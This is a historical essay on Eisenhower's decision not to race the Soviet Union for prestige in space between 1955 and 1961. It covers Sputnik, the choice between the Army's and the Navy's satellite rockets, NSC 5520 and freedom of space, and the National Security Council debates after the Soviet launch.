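# Eisenhower's refusal to race the Soviet Union for prestige in space, 1955–1961

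## What was at stake in space in 1957, and who decided US policy?

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. The United States had announced plans for a satellite more than two years earlier but had not yet launched one. President Dwight D. Eisenhower said the US programme was sound and would keep to its schedule. He was a Republican who had commanded the Allied armies in western Europe in the Second World War. For the rest of his term, which ended in January 1961, he resisted calls to spend heavily on beating the Soviet Union to the next achievement in space. He gave priority to long-range missiles, reconnaissance satellites and a sound budget. His critics called this complacency, and many also accused him of allowing a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles that did not exist.

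Eisenhower refused to enter a prestige race, a contest in which states spend to be seen as first, whether or not the result has any direct military, scientific or economic use. He was willing to compete in missiles. The public found the two contests hard to separate in 1957 because the rocket that launched Sputnik was a missile.

### Missiles and satellites

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead between the United States and the Soviet Union. A bomber needed hours for that journey, while an ICBM would need about half an hour. For most of its powered flight, an ICBM does the same work as a satellite launcher. It lifts a load above the atmosphere and accelerates it to a very high speed before its engines stop.

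In *Introduction to Outer Space* (1958), a pamphlet for the general reader, the President's Science Advisory Committee used a thrown stone to explain the difference between falling back to earth and orbiting it. At 15,000 miles an hour, the stone would cross the Atlantic before it came down. At about 18,000, it would fall all the way around the earth and return to its starting point at the same speed. That speed is five miles a second. In one second a falling object drops about 16 feet, and the earth's surface curves away by roughly the same amount over five miles, so the object gets no closer to the ground.

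On these figures, a warhead bound for another continent needs about five-sixths of the speed of a satellite. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a pound of warhead needs only about 70 per cent as much energy as a pound in orbit. A country that can orbit a given weight can therefore send at least that weight across an ocean.

The Soviet Union launched its first satellite on a modified ICBM, the R-7. Asif Siddiqi's *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year* describes how Sergei Korolev, the chief Soviet missile designer, received the order to build the R-7 in May 1954 and wrote to the government six days later that the same rocket could launch a satellite. The R-7 failed three times in the summer of 1957, then flew 6,500 kilometres to Kamchatka, on the Pacific coast, on 21 August. To turn it into a satellite launcher, Korolev's engineers removed a 300-kilogram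 radio package, changed the engruns' burn times and replaced the warhead container with a new nose section. The rocket produced about 398 tons of thrust at launch, and Sputnik 1 weighed 83.6 kilograms. Sputnik 2 followed within a month with 508 kilograms of payload, according to NASA's history *One Small Ball in the Air*.

Eisenhower accepted part of this inference. In *The President's News Conference* (1957), he told reporters five days after Sputnik that the launch proved the Soviet Union had "a very powerful thrust" in its rockets, and that this was important. But a warhead must also survive the heat of its return through the atmosphere and land close to its target, neither of which a satellite has to do. Until one knew how accurate the Soviet missiles were, he argued, "you know nothing at all about their usefulness in warfare". He was technically correct, but the point offered limited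 comfort because a missile needs less accuracy to hit a target as large as a city.

Sputnik was evidence about Soviet missiles, but a late or failed Vanguard, the rocket meant to launch the US satellite, was not evidence about American ones. The administration kept Vanguard separate from its military missiles. As Eisenhower explained in *Statement by the President Summarizing Facts* (1957), the pace of the satellite project therefore did not indicate progress on missiles.

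The public feared that a satellite passing overhead could drop a bomb, but the President's Science Advisory Committee concluded that the earth was "the best weapons carrier". A bomb released from a satellite would keep the satellite's speed and stay in orbit beside it. Bringing it straight down would take a rocket as large as an ICBM, which the attacker would first have to carry into space. A small push would make the bomb spiral in gradually, but the attacker would then be firing from a moving platform halfway round the world, with none of the advantages of a base on the ground.

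Sputnik 1 could not spy on anyone either. Of its 83.6 kilograms, 51 were the power supply, and most of the remaining equipment was for two radio transmitters and temperature control. The committee thought that a larger satellite with a fairly elaborate camera could certainly collect reconnaissance from 200 miles up, and the United States was already working towards such a satellite, which became the secret CORONA programme. Satellites could therefore have military value, but a small one carrying a radio added nothing to the danger that the R-7 had posed since August, with or without a satellite on top.

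### What each side had promised

Both governments had presented their satellites as scientific projects. The International Geophysical Year (IGY), which ran from July 1957 to December 1958, was a programme of coordinated research on the earth and its upper atmosphere, supported by sixty-seven nations and timed for a peak in the sun's activity. On 4 October 1954, three years to the day before Sputnik, its governing committee met in Rome and recommended that "thought be given to the launching of small satellite vehicles". Americans had sponsored the idea, and the Soviet delegates did not comment on it. *Summary Minutes of the Eighth Meeting* (U.S. National Committee for the International Geophysical Year, 1955) includes the recommendation among the papers the committee used to prepare the American proposal.

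On 29 July 1955, Eisenhower's press secretary, James Hagerty, announced in a statement reproduced by NASA that the United States would launch "small earth-circling satellites" during the International Geophysical Year (IGY). The White House promised to share the data with scientists everywhere. Over the next two years, US officials also told the other IGY committees what radio frequency the satellite would use, so that any country could track it.

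Four days after the American announcement, the Soviet Union replied through Leonid Sedov, a specialist in gas dynamics attending a congress in Copenhagen. He called about fifty journalists to the Soviet embassy and told them that a launch would be possible within two years. Siddiqi notes that no Soviet satellite project had official approval at the time. Korolev used the American announcement to get one approved, and at the end of August a government commission allowed him to use an R-7 rocket. The Soviet promise stayed vague in public, although Soviet magazines for radio amateurs printed the tracking frequencies in the summer of 1957, which hardly anyone in the West noticed. A month before the launch, Ivan Bardin, the head of the Soviet IGY committee, passed through Montreal and told the press to expect a satellite late that year or early in 1958. The news report *Launching of Satellites*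 carried the forecast as far as New Zealand.

Sputnik thus fulfilled an undertaking that the Soviet Union had given in the open. Neither government had promised to be first.

### Prestige, and why only one side can be first

The President's Science Advisory Committee listed prestige as one of four reasons for a national space programme, along with curiosity, defence and scientific observation. The committee wrote that strength in space would raise the prestige of the United States "among the peoples of the world" and create confidence in its science, industry and arms. An achievement brings prestige only if other people know about it and are impressed, whereas a reconnaissance satellite is just as useful, and perhaps more so, if nobody hears of it.

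Only one country can launch the first satellite, and a later satellite is still second even if it carries better instruments. By contrast, two countries can both gain from scientific satellites, because two sets of measurements are better than one, and both can have enough missiles to deter an attack, whichever built its missiles earlier. If each side doubles its spending to launch a satellite sooner, one still loses and gets only the satellite's ordinary usefulness for its money. The loser can always enter another contest, such as putting the first animal or the first person in orbit. By the end of 1959, this way of judging success had entered official policy papers. The National Aeronautics and Space Council (1959), which advised the president on space, described the field as one of intense competition, characterised so far by comparison of Soviet and US activities.

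Racing the United States led Korolev to give up most of the science planned for the first Soviet satellite. His original design, Object D, was to weigh between 1,000 and 1,400 kilograms, including 200 to 300 kilograms of scientific instruments. Late in 1956 it was behind schedule, and Korolev had received a mistaken report that a US missile fired from Florida in September was a failed attempt to launch a satellite. In January 1957 he asked permission to fly a much simpler satellite before the IGY opened, with a transmitter and batteries in place of the instruments. In the last week before the launch, he moved it from 6 to 4 October. American scientists were due to present a paper called "Satellite Over the Planet" in Washington on the 6th, and he suspected that a launch would accompany it. Soviet intelligence officers assured him that it would not, and there was no American launch that day.

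It is less clear how far the Soviet state shared Korolev's purpose. Donald Quarles, the US deputy secretary of defense, told colleagues six days after Sputnik that being first had been a prime Soviet objective. That fits Korolev, who overcame resistance on the launch commission by threatening to refer the question of national priority to the Communist Party's leaders. But the reaction of Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, fits poorly. Siddiqi quotes Khrushchev's recollection that he congratulated the engineers by telephone and "calmly went to bed". The next morning *Pravda*, the party newspaper, did not make the satellite its main headline. Soviet leaders began to exploit Sputnik in earnest once they saw the uproar in the West, and they learned its value largely from that reaction.

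### Who made US policy

Quarles was speaking to the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for security policy, whose numbered papers set out what the government would do. NASA's *Korolev and Freedom of Space* relates that the council approved NSC 5520, the paper on the scientific satellite, on 26 May 1955, and Eisenhower approved it the next day. His approval was the decisive one because the council's role was to advise him. More than thirty officials attended when the council took up Sputnik on 10 October 1957, and they heard from the intelligence chief, the Defense Department, the scientists and the State Department (National Security Council, 1957). Formally, the council "discussed" the subject and "noted" the president's view that the existing programme should stand.

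Quarles was more important than his title suggests. He oversaw military research when the satellite programme began in 1955, and until his death in May 1959 he knew the programme's history better than any other Pentagon official.

After Sputnik, Eisenhower turned for scientific advice to James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had led a secret study in 1955 of how to guard against surprise attack. In November 1957 Killian became the first special assistant to the president for science and technology. He also chaired the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), whose eighteen members in early 1958 included the physicists Hans Bethe and Isidor Rabi and the head of Polaroid, Edwin Land. George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist on the committee, succeeded Killian in July 1959 and kept a diary of his time in the White House. These advisers had access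 to the president and were independent of the armed services, which were all promoting their own rockets.

The Bureau of the Budget reviewed every department's funding requests before they went to Congress. Maurice Stans attended the October meeting as the bureau's deputy director and ran the bureau from March 1958 until the end of the administration. Congress, where Democrats controlled both houses, approved the funds and could call officials to testify.

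The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) opened as a civilian agency on 1 October 1958, almost a year after Sputnik's launch. It was formed around an older aeronautical research body with 8,000 employees and an annual budget of about $100 million. Its first administrator was T. Keith Glennan, an engineer who had been president of the Case Institute of Technology in Cleveland. NASA took over civilian space work, while the military and the Central Intelligence Agency kept the missiles and reconnaissance satellites.

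The US Information Agency (USIA) ran American publicity abroad. It was also the part of the government that tried to measure prestige, in the sense of what other people think, by polling foreign opinion. Its director also sat in on the October meeting.

### Dates, 1955–1961

- 29 July 1955: The White House announces a US scientific satellite for the IGY.
- 4 October 1957: The Soviet Union launches Sputnik 1.
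- 3 November 1957: The Soviet Union launches Sputnik 2, with the dog Laika on board.
- 6 December 1957: A Vanguard rocket carrying a small test satellite explodes on the launch pad in Florida.
- 31 January 1958: A modified Army missile puts Explorer 1, the first US satellite, into orbit.
- 29 July 1958: Eisenhower signs the act creating NASA.
- 1 October 1958: NASA begins work.
- 1 May 1960: Soviet air defences bring down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft.
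- 19 August 1960: A US aircraft catches the capsule holding the first CORONA film.
- 8 November 1960: John F. Kennedy, a Democrat, defeats Vice President Richard Nixon in the presidential election.
- 20 January 1961: Eisenhower hands over the presidency to Kennedy.

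## Why did the United States not try to launch the first satellite?

In May 1955 the Eisenhower administration approved a scientific satellite to be launched by the end of 1958. Officials predicted that the first country into orbit would gain prestige, but they set no date for beating the Soviet Union. They then chose a rocket that needed more development than the Army's and rejected the Army's offer of an earlier launch. Historians know most of this from declassified papers. They still disagree about the motive, because the administration also wanted a legal precedent for reconnaissance satellites, which a Soviet satellite could set as well as an American one.

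### NSC 5520, May 1955

The National Security Council's Planning Board drafted NSC 5520 at the request of the Defense Department. The board proposed a satellite of 5 to 10 pounds, which the armed services could launch in 1957 or 1958 using adapted parts of existing rockets. Even without instruments, it would let scientists work out the density of the air at extreme altitudes from the rate at which its orbit decayed. Tracking it would also be practice for missile defence, since it would move at about the speed and altitude of an ICBM. The board put the cost at $15 million to $20 million and cautioned that early estimates for such projects often turned out too low. The declassified file also contains a memorandum sent to every holder of the paper after Sputnik, the council's *Implications of the Soviet Earth Satellite for U.S. Security* (1957).

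The Defense Department could go ahead as long as the satellite did not "materially delay other major Defense programs". According to *Seeking Government Support for a Satellite Program*, a chapter of NASA's history of Vanguard, the council members had the intermediate-range and intercontinental missiles in mind when they endorsed the plan. The board also wanted an international sponsor, such as the IGY, to emphasise that the satellite was peaceful. But it would accept one only if the arrangement kept the launching method secret, left the United States free to pursue other satellites, and did not imply that a satellite needed the consent of the countries it passed over.

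The condition about consent protected freedom of space, the principle that a satellite may pass over any country without permission. A state controls the airspace above its territory, but in 1955 nobody had settled how high that airspace reached. The limit mattered because the United States wanted to photograph the Soviet Union and had no lawful way to do it from the air. R. Cargill Hall's *Origins of U.S. Space Policy* describes how, in early 1956, the Air Force released 516 balloons carrying cameras from western Europe to drift across Soviet territory. The balloons clearly violated Soviet sovereignty, Moscow protested, and Eisenhower stopped the flights within weeks. If a harmless scientific satellite crossed every country on its path and no government objected, it would set a precedent for a later satellite with a camera. In February 1955, Killian's panel on surprise attack had recommended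 that the government start on a very small satellite at once and re-examine the law of space.

The board expected "considerable prestige and psychological benefits" for the first nation to launch a satellite. It argued that other governments would see the connection with intercontinental missiles, and that a Soviet success might weaken their determination to resist Communist threats. This was a fair forecast of the alarm of October 1957. Yet the board recommended only that the United States develop the ability to launch a small satellite by 1958.

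Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to the president, saw the danger as more urgent. In a letter of 17 May, which the council's staff attached to the paper, he wrote that the stake of prestige "makes this a race that we cannot afford to lose". He feared the "costly consequences" of a Soviet achievement that people everywhere would see as a symbol of scientific progress. His advice was mostly about publicity. He said the United States should announce its satellite as soon as it offered it to the IGY, because otherwise the Soviet Union might announce one first. It should also begin work on a larger satellite alongside the small one, since the Soviet Union could make a small American success look trivial by following it with something more sophisticated. He did not ask the council to relax the rule about the missiles.

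Eisenhower took the advice about the announcement and agreed on 27 July to make the plan public two days later, before anyone had chosen a rocket, because intelligence reports suggested that the Soviets might announce first. The administration did not treat the choice of rocket as equally urgent.

### The Navy's rocket or the Army's

Quarles asked a committee of eight civilian scientists, led by Homer Stewart of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, to compare the services' plans. He told them to treat the satellite as purely scientific and to avoid any interference with the missiles. None of the members saw NSC 5520 or Rockefeller's letter. A launch at any time during the IGY was acceptable, so the committee had little reason to favor a plan that promised an early one.

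The Air Force offered Atlas, the ICBM it was developing, but admitted that even a minimal satellite would compete with the missile for test stands and skilled people. The committee put that plan aside. The remaining candidates were Project Orbiter, which Wernher von Braun's team had designed at the Army's Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, and a plan from the Naval Research Laboratory that became Vanguard.

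| | Project Orbiter (Army) | Vanguard (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | Redstone missile, already in testing, 75,000 pounds of thrust | Modified Viking research rocket, under 30,000 pounds of thrust |
| Upper stages | Three, two of them clusters of small rockets | Two single rockets |
| First satellite, as proposed | 5 pounds | 40 pounds with instruments, later cut to 21.5 |
| Tracking | Optical at first, with radio tracking added | Minitrack, a radio system |

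The Navy had a much better satellite. Its plan specified experiments on hydrogen in space and on the earth's magnetic field, and its radio tracking system, Minitrack, could follow the satellite by day or night. Minitrack found the satellite's direction by comparing the arrival of its radio signal at two antennas a known distance apart. An observer with a telescope could see a small satellite only in clear weather around dawn and dusk.

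The committee disagreed about the rockets, as NASA's *Selecting a Satellite Plan* recounts. The majority thought the Redstone was too heavy and the Army's clusters were less reliable than single rockets, and they saw more room for growth in the Navy's design. Its liquid-fuelled second stage would lift the last stage to about 300 miles before the final push into orbit. The rocket had to point within 0.67 degrees of the right direction at 200 miles, but only within 2 degrees at 300 miles, so it could use simpler steering equipment. The Navy's Viking was also a research rocket, and using it would keep the satellite separate from weapons work.

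Stewart and Clifford Furnas, the chancellor of the University of Buffalo, preferred the Army's rocket, the Redstone, which was already flying and had its own test range. The Navy would have to develop two new upper stages and ask for space at the launch site in Florida. They considered the margins for error of the Navy's Viking "at the limit of current engineering knowledge". With the IGY due to end in 1958, Stewart wanted to start from hardware that already had a track record.

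On 3 August 1955 three members voted for the Navy and two for the Army. Two others said they were not missile experts and joined the majority, making the result five to two. The eighth member, the astronomer Robert McMath, was ill, but was rumoured to favour the Army. His vote would have tied the count at three each, and the two non-experts might then have sided with the Army.

Furnas later said that the committee had wanted the Army's rocket to carry the Navy's instruments. It gave up the idea because no service would lend people, money or even information to a project that would bring credit to another. The members decided that "breaking the space barrier" would be easier than "breaking the interservice barrier". Quarles still argued for the combination at a meeting of his policy council on 16 August, and almost overturned the result.

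The Army appealed as well. Major General Leslie Simon told the Pentagon that the existing Redstone could make its first orbital flight in January 1957 if approval came at once. He expected the Soviet Union to be ready at about that time and argued that "U.S. prestige dictates that every effort should be made" to meet the date. The committee's instructions had left out prestige.

The Navy answered with a faster schedule. Milton Rosen, who led its design team, had first estimated that a launch would take thirty months. The Martin company, which built the Viking, thought eighteen would be enough. Rosen accepted the lower figure against his own judgment because, he said, the laboratory was "fighting for our lives" against a competitor that also promised eighteen months. The committee now saw little difference in timing and kept to its choice, which the Pentagon confirmed on 9 September 1955.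 The eighteen-month schedule would have meant a launch in March 1957, but Vanguard reached orbit in March 1958, thirty months after the Pentagon's decision, as Rosen had first estimated.

Some critics have blamed prejudice against von Braun and his colleagues, who had built the V-2 missile for Nazi Germany. Stewart acknowledged privately in 1960 that some members disliked the idea of launching an American satellite on a descendant of the V-2, but he thought this had little effect. The Space Review's *Vanguard’s sixty-year spaceflight heritage* reports a talk in which Michael Neufeld, a biographer of von Braun, similarly concluded that anti-German feeling seemed to have swayed one vote and so was not decisive. But the first count was three to two, so one vote could have changed the result. Even so, the Navy's better satellite and its promise of a launch in eighteen months are enough to explain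 the result without prejudice.

### What the Army could have done by 1956

The Army went on developing its rocket for other purposes. On 20 September 1956 it launched a Jupiter-C, a Redstone with extra stages on top, from Cape Canaveral. Korolev mistook this flight for a failed satellite launch. The Jupiter-C was almost identical to the rocket that put Explorer 1 into orbit sixteen months later, according to Invention & Technology's *How America Chose Not To Beat Sputnik Into Space*. The Jupiter-C's fourth stage was a dummy, but with a working one the rocket could have put a small payload into orbit.

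An attempt that autumn might have failed, as first attempts often did, but the Army had time to try again. The Soviet R-7 did not fly successfully until August 1957, so Korolev could not have beaten an American launch in the first half of that year. Simon's date of January 1957 was optimistic, but the Army could have missed it by six months and still been first.

Von Braun lobbied in 1956 and 1957 for a chance to launch a satellite. The Pentagon refused, saying it had decided carefully and would keep to its decision. That was a reasonable way to treat a disappointed competitor, but it also meant that nobody reconsidered the decision when the Army had a rocket in flight and the Navy was still developing one.

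After Sputnik, many people thought the choice was absurd. In Time's *Why It Failed to Live Up to Its Name*, I. M. Levitt, the director of a Philadelphia planetarium, called the 1955 decision an "astonishing piece of stupidity". His criticism is fair only if the government had asked for the earliest possible satellite. The Stewart committee had been looking for the best scientific satellite that could fly before the end of 1958 without disrupting missile development.

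### The meeting of 10 May 1957

By April 1957 the estimated cost of Vanguard had risen to $110 million, more than five times the upper figure in NSC 5520. Eisenhower had the council discuss it on 10 May, and the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 322d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records the debate.

The president was annoyed. He reminded the council that it had approved six satellites only to be reasonably sure of getting one into orbit. It had never planned for the costly instruments that the scientists were now putting into all six. He said national prestige depended on getting a satellite into orbit, not on what was inside it. He disliked the tendency to "gold-plate" the satellite before anyone had shown that the launch would work. William Holaday, who presented the Defense Department's report, admitted to some chromium plating. Charles Wilson, the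 secretary of defense, complained that the project had "too many promoters and no bankers". He did not regard it as vital to defense and resented paying for it from his emergency research fund.

Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, argued for continuing on political grounds. Scientists around the world had welcomed the American plan. If the Soviet Union launched a satellite and the United States had given up trying, Soviet propagandists could boast that their scientists were superior and say that the Americans had abandoned peaceful research to prepare for war. Christian Herter of the State Department supported the project for the prestige it would bring. Detlev Bronk, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, spoke of better knowledge of the weather and radio communication, and of a new epoch in science.

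Stopping the programme early would also have saved little money. Robert Cutler, the president's assistant for national security, had heard the suggestion that the government might stop once it had orbited a simple test satellite, but the six instrumented satellites were already in production. Eisenhower concluded that the United States could not back out. He allowed the programme to continue on "no more elaborate basis than at present", with a limit of $110 million, and told the scientists to look again for savings. He also concluded that in future the government should avoid bragging until it had succeeded.

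In the published record, officials cited prestige only as a reason not to abandon the satellite program, and nobody proposed paying for an earlier launch or using the Army's rocket. Wilson observed that deadlines made large scientific projects more expensive. Eisenhower's reasoning could have led him to choose a small, simple satellite on whichever rocket was ready soonest, but he used it to argue for a cheaper Vanguard. The plan did not change even after Dulles warned Quarles in July that the Soviet Union could probably launch a satellite that year.

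### The conference of 8 October 1957

Four days after Sputnik, Eisenhower met Quarles and other defence and science officials at the White House. The National Archives' *Eisenhower Sputnik Conference Memo* covers the two-page record of the meeting by his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster. The president asked about a report that the Redstone could have orbited a satellite many months earlier. Quarles replied that it undoubtedly could have done so a year or more before. He said the government's scientific advisers had preferred to keep the satellite separate from military work, partly to stress its peaceful character and partly to keep foreign scientists away from parts used in American missiles. He added that the Army now believed it could launch in four months, about a month ahead of Vanguard.

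His explanation simplified what had happened. Security had played little part in the Stewart committee's discussions, because its members knew that any launcher would contain secret guidance equipment. Quarles himself had argued in August 1955 for putting the Navy's satellite on the Army's missile.

He then consoled the president by saying that the Russians had unintentionally done the United States "a good turn" by establishing the idea of freedom of space. Sputnik was passing over dozens of countries, and their governments seemed to accept its right to do so. The Soviet Union would now find it awkward to object when an American satellite crossed Soviet territory. Eisenhower asked those present to look five years ahead and asked about a reconnaissance satellite. He saw no reason to change the existing programme, and defended it to reporters the next day and to the council the day after.

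### Did the administration hold back on purpose?

Quarles's remark has encouraged a theory that the administration let the Soviet Union go first. Walter McDougall made the best-known case for a hidden purpose in *The Heavens and the Earth* (1985), a political history of the space age. He and Eisenhower's biographer Stephen Ambrose worked from a copy of NSC 5520 with passages missing, which they guessed concerned intelligence. McDougall argued that the scientific satellite was meant to clear the way for military ones. He also suspected that the Navy's plan won because it looked more civilian, and that the administration had knowingly accepted the risk of a Soviet first because that too would establish the right to pass overhead. He did not claim that anyone had ordered a delay.

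Documents released later confirmed the guess about intelligence. Hall showed in 1995 that Killian's panel had recommended reconnaissance satellites as well as the small scientific one, and he treated the scientific satellite as a stalking horse for them. Dwayne Day, a historian of the space programme, then obtained the full text of NSC 5520, which includes the words "intelligence purposes". Day writes in *Tinker, tailor, satellite, spy*, published in The Space Review, that the Eisenhower Library later released the intelligence section of the panel's report, which recommended both the reconnaissance satellite and the policy of freedom of space. He traces the idea to Richard Bissell, a CIA official who later ran the CORONA programme.

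It is harder to judge how much this motive mattered compared with science and prestige. Kenneth Osgood, a historian of American Cold War propaganda, is among those who have questioned whether overflight was as central as McDougall and Hall made it. The text of NSC 5520 gives some support to this doubt, because the board discussed prestige and freedom of space in the same paragraph, mentioned prestige first, and did not rank either above the other.

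The evidence counts against McDougall's suspicion about the choice of Vanguard. The committee's members knew nothing of the plan for a legal precedent. Quarles did know, but he tried to give the launch to the Army, which he is unlikely to have done if he thought a military rocket would ruin the precedent. Day also considers the committee's choice defensible on its merits, because the Pentagon wanted a scientifically useful satellite more than a stunt. When the committee confirmed its decision, it believed Vanguard could fly in March 1957, so choosing the Navy did not look like a decision to come second.

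No document records an official proposing to let the Soviet Union launch first, and several facts are hard to reconcile with such a plan. When Vanguard ran over budget, Bissell had the CIA contribute several million dollars to it. At the private conference on 8 October, where Eisenhower had no reason to pretend, he asked whether the Redstone could have launched a satellite sooner. The recollections of Vanguard's engineers in The Space Review's *Sputnik's effect on Vanguard* also suggest there was no such plan, though they are weaker evidence because the engineers might never have been told of a secret decision at the top. Martin Votaw, who worked on the satellite's radio equipment, remembered paid overtime from the start of the project and work that was "always full speed ahead". He also remembered a memorandum of 2 October announcing that the overtime would end on Friday 4 October, the day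 Sputnik was launched.

There is much stronger evidence that the administration was indifferent to being first than that it intended to let the Soviet Union go first. Officials had Rockefeller's warning in 1955, Simon's offer the same summer, a nearly complete satellite launcher in 1956 and Dulles's estimate in July 1957. A government determined to be first would have ordered the Army's rocket as a backup, for a small fraction of what it was spending on missiles. Colonel Terrill, who wrote a history of the Air Force and space law, concludes that the administration cared little about being first as long as other countries accepted free passage, and that it clearly underestimated the propaganda value of a first launch. The legal precedent helps explain this lack of concern, because a Soviet satellite would embarrass the United States but also help establish free passage.

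## What did Eisenhower think a space first was worth?

Eisenhower thought a satellite was worth the knowledge or the military advantage it provided. He accepted that a space first, an achievement in space that people value mainly because nobody has done it before, could also bring prestige, but he was unwilling to pay much for that. He never set out his reasoning in one place. His remarks between October 1957 and the spring of 1958 nevertheless fit together as an argument:

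1. A satellite is worth what it contributes to science or defence.
2. Sputnik gave the Soviet Union little of either beyond what its rocket already provided.
3. Being first may bring a political advantage, but that is not reason enough to change a sound programme.
4. The United States cannot lead in every field, so it has to choose.
5. The Cold War will last for decades, and a country that spends more than its economy can bear will weaken what it is trying to defend.

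Eisenhower concluded that the United States should keep to its own schedule and spend its money where it would gain most in knowledge or security. Most of the public alarm was about the military danger, which he had good reason to discount. Arthur Larson, director of the US Information Agency, raised an objection inside the government that was harder to answer. He doubted that the country could treat the political advantage so lightly if the Soviet Union kept winning.

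### The press conference of 9 October 1957

At a press conference after Sputnik's launch, a reporter asked Eisenhower whether American scientists had made a mistake by not recognizing that they were in a race and not asking for top priority. Eisenhower said they had not, because the value of a satellite orbiting the earth was "still problematical". The scientists had proposed the project to learn about temperature, radiation and air pressure at great heights, and he knew of no reason why they should have urged him to do it before anybody else. A radiation measurement is just as useful to a physicist if another country's satellite is already in orbit. Eisenhower said the scientists he had consulted since the launch were even pleased, because Sputnik had shown that an object would stay up.

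Another reporter asked Eisenhower whether having a Russian satellite overhead made him more worried about the nation's security. He replied that the satellite itself did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". Putting an object into orbit required no new scientific discovery, so it added no new threat. He made an exception for the power of the Soviet rocket.

Eisenhower raised the political objection himself. He told reporters they would say that the Soviets had gained a great psychological advantage throughout the world, and that "in the political sense that is possibly true". *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, Wagner's (2024) chapter on Eisenhower's response, gives the words as "probably true", which makes the concession stronger than it was. Eisenhower said officials had mentioned this advantage more than once before the launch, but it had not seemed a reason to "grow hysterical".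 He accepted that being first had some political value and denied only that this should determine the timetable.

He also said that the programme had never been a race. That was true of the policy, but he went too far when he added that nobody had ever suggested one to him. Rockefeller had used the word in his letter of May 1955, and Eisenhower had taken his advice about announcing the satellite early. By January 1958 he was complaining to Republican leaders that the United States had fallen behind "in a contest which we never considered a contest", according to the White House aide Minnich's notes in *Record of Legislative Leadership Meeting* (1958). The complaint was fair, but his refusal to race could not stop other people from comparing the two countries.

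In public, Eisenhower left out some of the value he saw in satellites. When a reporter asked whether they would be important for watching other countries, he said "Not at this time" and described that prospect as a long way off. He had asked his officials about a reconnaissance satellite only the day before, and Wagner thinks surveillance was the use that interested him most. But that interest gave him no reason to hurry a scientific satellite into orbit, because a camera would be as useful on the tenth satellite as on the first, and Sputnik was already helping to establish the right of satellites to pass over other countries.

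Eisenhower turned this reasoning into a test for new projects in a speech in Oklahoma City on 13 November. He said that the size and cost of a scientific satellite should suit its scientific job, and that the urgency of a military one should depend on how its probable value compared with that of other defence projects. *Into the Unknown Together* (Erickson, 2005), a history of the Pentagon's relations with NASA, quotes the passage. Neither rule counted beating the Soviet Union as a benefit. Five days later, Quarles applied the same test to the Moon. He told Congress that the country must not be talked into hitting the Moon with a rocket "just to be first", unless it stood to gain something of real scientific or military significance.

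Herbert York, who became the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, later said that for Eisenhower and his science advisers prestige "could be a fine dividend" but never the sole reason for a project. On this view, a project must be useful enough to justify its cost without the prestige. The rule protects well against stunts, but it also excludes any project that would be worth its cost only because of the prestige.

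### From $22 million to $110 million

Eisenhower told the reporters how the satellite's budget had grown. He first approved $22 million to launch a small satellite, then $66 million after the scientists found that it could carry a considerable set of instruments. They also needed specially equipped observation stations to follow it, which raised the total to $110 million, five times the original figure, with a warning that it might go higher.

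Eisenhower told the story to answer the charge that he had underfunded the project. He said he had agreed to every increase and that there had never been "one nickel asked for accelerating the program". He had been less generous in private, complaining to the council in May about gold-plating the same satellite. But he was right about speed, because the extra money had gone toward better measurements rather than an earlier launch.

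The example also helps explain why he feared a race. The cost had risen fivefold even though the project had a fixed purpose and a comfortable deadline. In a race, the government would also have had reason to pay for speed, and to pay more after each new Soviet achievement. Scientific needs can grow too, as these did, but an official can ask whether another instrument is worth its price. He would find it much harder to judge how much money is enough to stay ahead of a rival who keeps his plans secret.

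The United States could nevertheless easily have afforded to hurry a single satellite. At the same press conference, Eisenhower put yearly spending on military research and development at $5.2 billion. The whole $110 million, spread over several years, was about 2 per cent of one year's spending. His objection to the cost is strong only against a long series of such efforts, which Larson proposed the next day.

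### The council meeting of 10 October 1957

Allen Dulles gave the first briefing, according to the National Security Council minutes, and said the launch had not come as a surprise. He described the satellite as one of three Soviet propaganda moves, along with the announcement of a successful ICBM test and the explosion of a large hydrogen bomb. He thought the Soviet boast that communism produced better science was aimed mainly at poorer countries.

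Quarles then reviewed the history of the American project, and Eisenhower joked that he was beginning to feel numb on the subject. Quarles said the government had never made launching first a major objective, although it had always known that the first launch would matter in the Cold War. He also reported that the Soviets had offered to carry American instruments on one of their satellites, and said the Pentagon was inclined to find a good reason to refuse. American instruments were better, so the United States would give away more than it gained. This was a sensible precaution, but it shows that officials were not thinking only of science, since they would have had good reason to consider the offer if they had wanted only data.

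Eisenhower had some concern for prestige. He had heard that the American satellite would fly lower than Sputnik, and he asked whether it would come down sooner and whether that would affect US prestige. Quarles conceded that it might not last as long but said it would teach scientists more. Sputnik 1 burned up after 92 days, but the first Vanguard satellite is still in orbit.

Bronk, of the National Academy of Sciences, spoke most strongly against competing. He was greatly concerned that the country might draw its whole scientific community "into a race to accomplish everything before the Russians do". Two days earlier he had told the White House that the United States could not keep changing its programme in response to every Soviet action. If it did, Soviet planners would in effect be choosing the subjects of American research. Eisenhower agreed and told the officials, many of whom would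 soon face Congress and the press, to say that they had a good plan and would stick to it.

Herter, for the State Department, called the first foreign reactions "pretty somber". The allies had been firm on the whole, though even the best of them wanted assurance that the Soviet Union had not overtaken the United States. Harold Stassen, the president's disarmament adviser, was calmer. He said diplomats at the United Nations were starting to see that the two powers could still annihilate each other and that nothing fundamental had changed.

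Larson spoke next, and said he hesitated because he was not sure he believed what he was about to say. He agreed that the country must not panic, but said that repeated losses to the Russians, like the one with the satellite, would add up to tremendous damage. He said the United States should therefore plan to achieve some of the next great breakthroughs first, such as putting a person in orbit or getting to the Moon, and asked whether any such plans existed.

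Eisenhower replied that he could hardly disagree with this if the Soviets were to win every time. But he said the United States could not start a vast programme of basic research in areas it knew nothing about and then try to outdo the Russians in every part of it. Above all, it must seek a military posture that the Russians would respect. When the discussion turned to missiles, he added that the Soviets were bound to be ahead in some fields.

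This reply answered a larger demand than Larson's, since he had asked the government to win some of the breakthroughs. A better reply would have been that nobody could be certain in 1957 which achievement the world would consider the next great one, so a government that wanted to be sure of winning it would have had to prepare for several. The Soviet Union could also choose whichever contest suited its large rocket. But Larson's first example, a person in orbit, was an obvious candidate, and the government could have discussed its cost without promising to win everything else.

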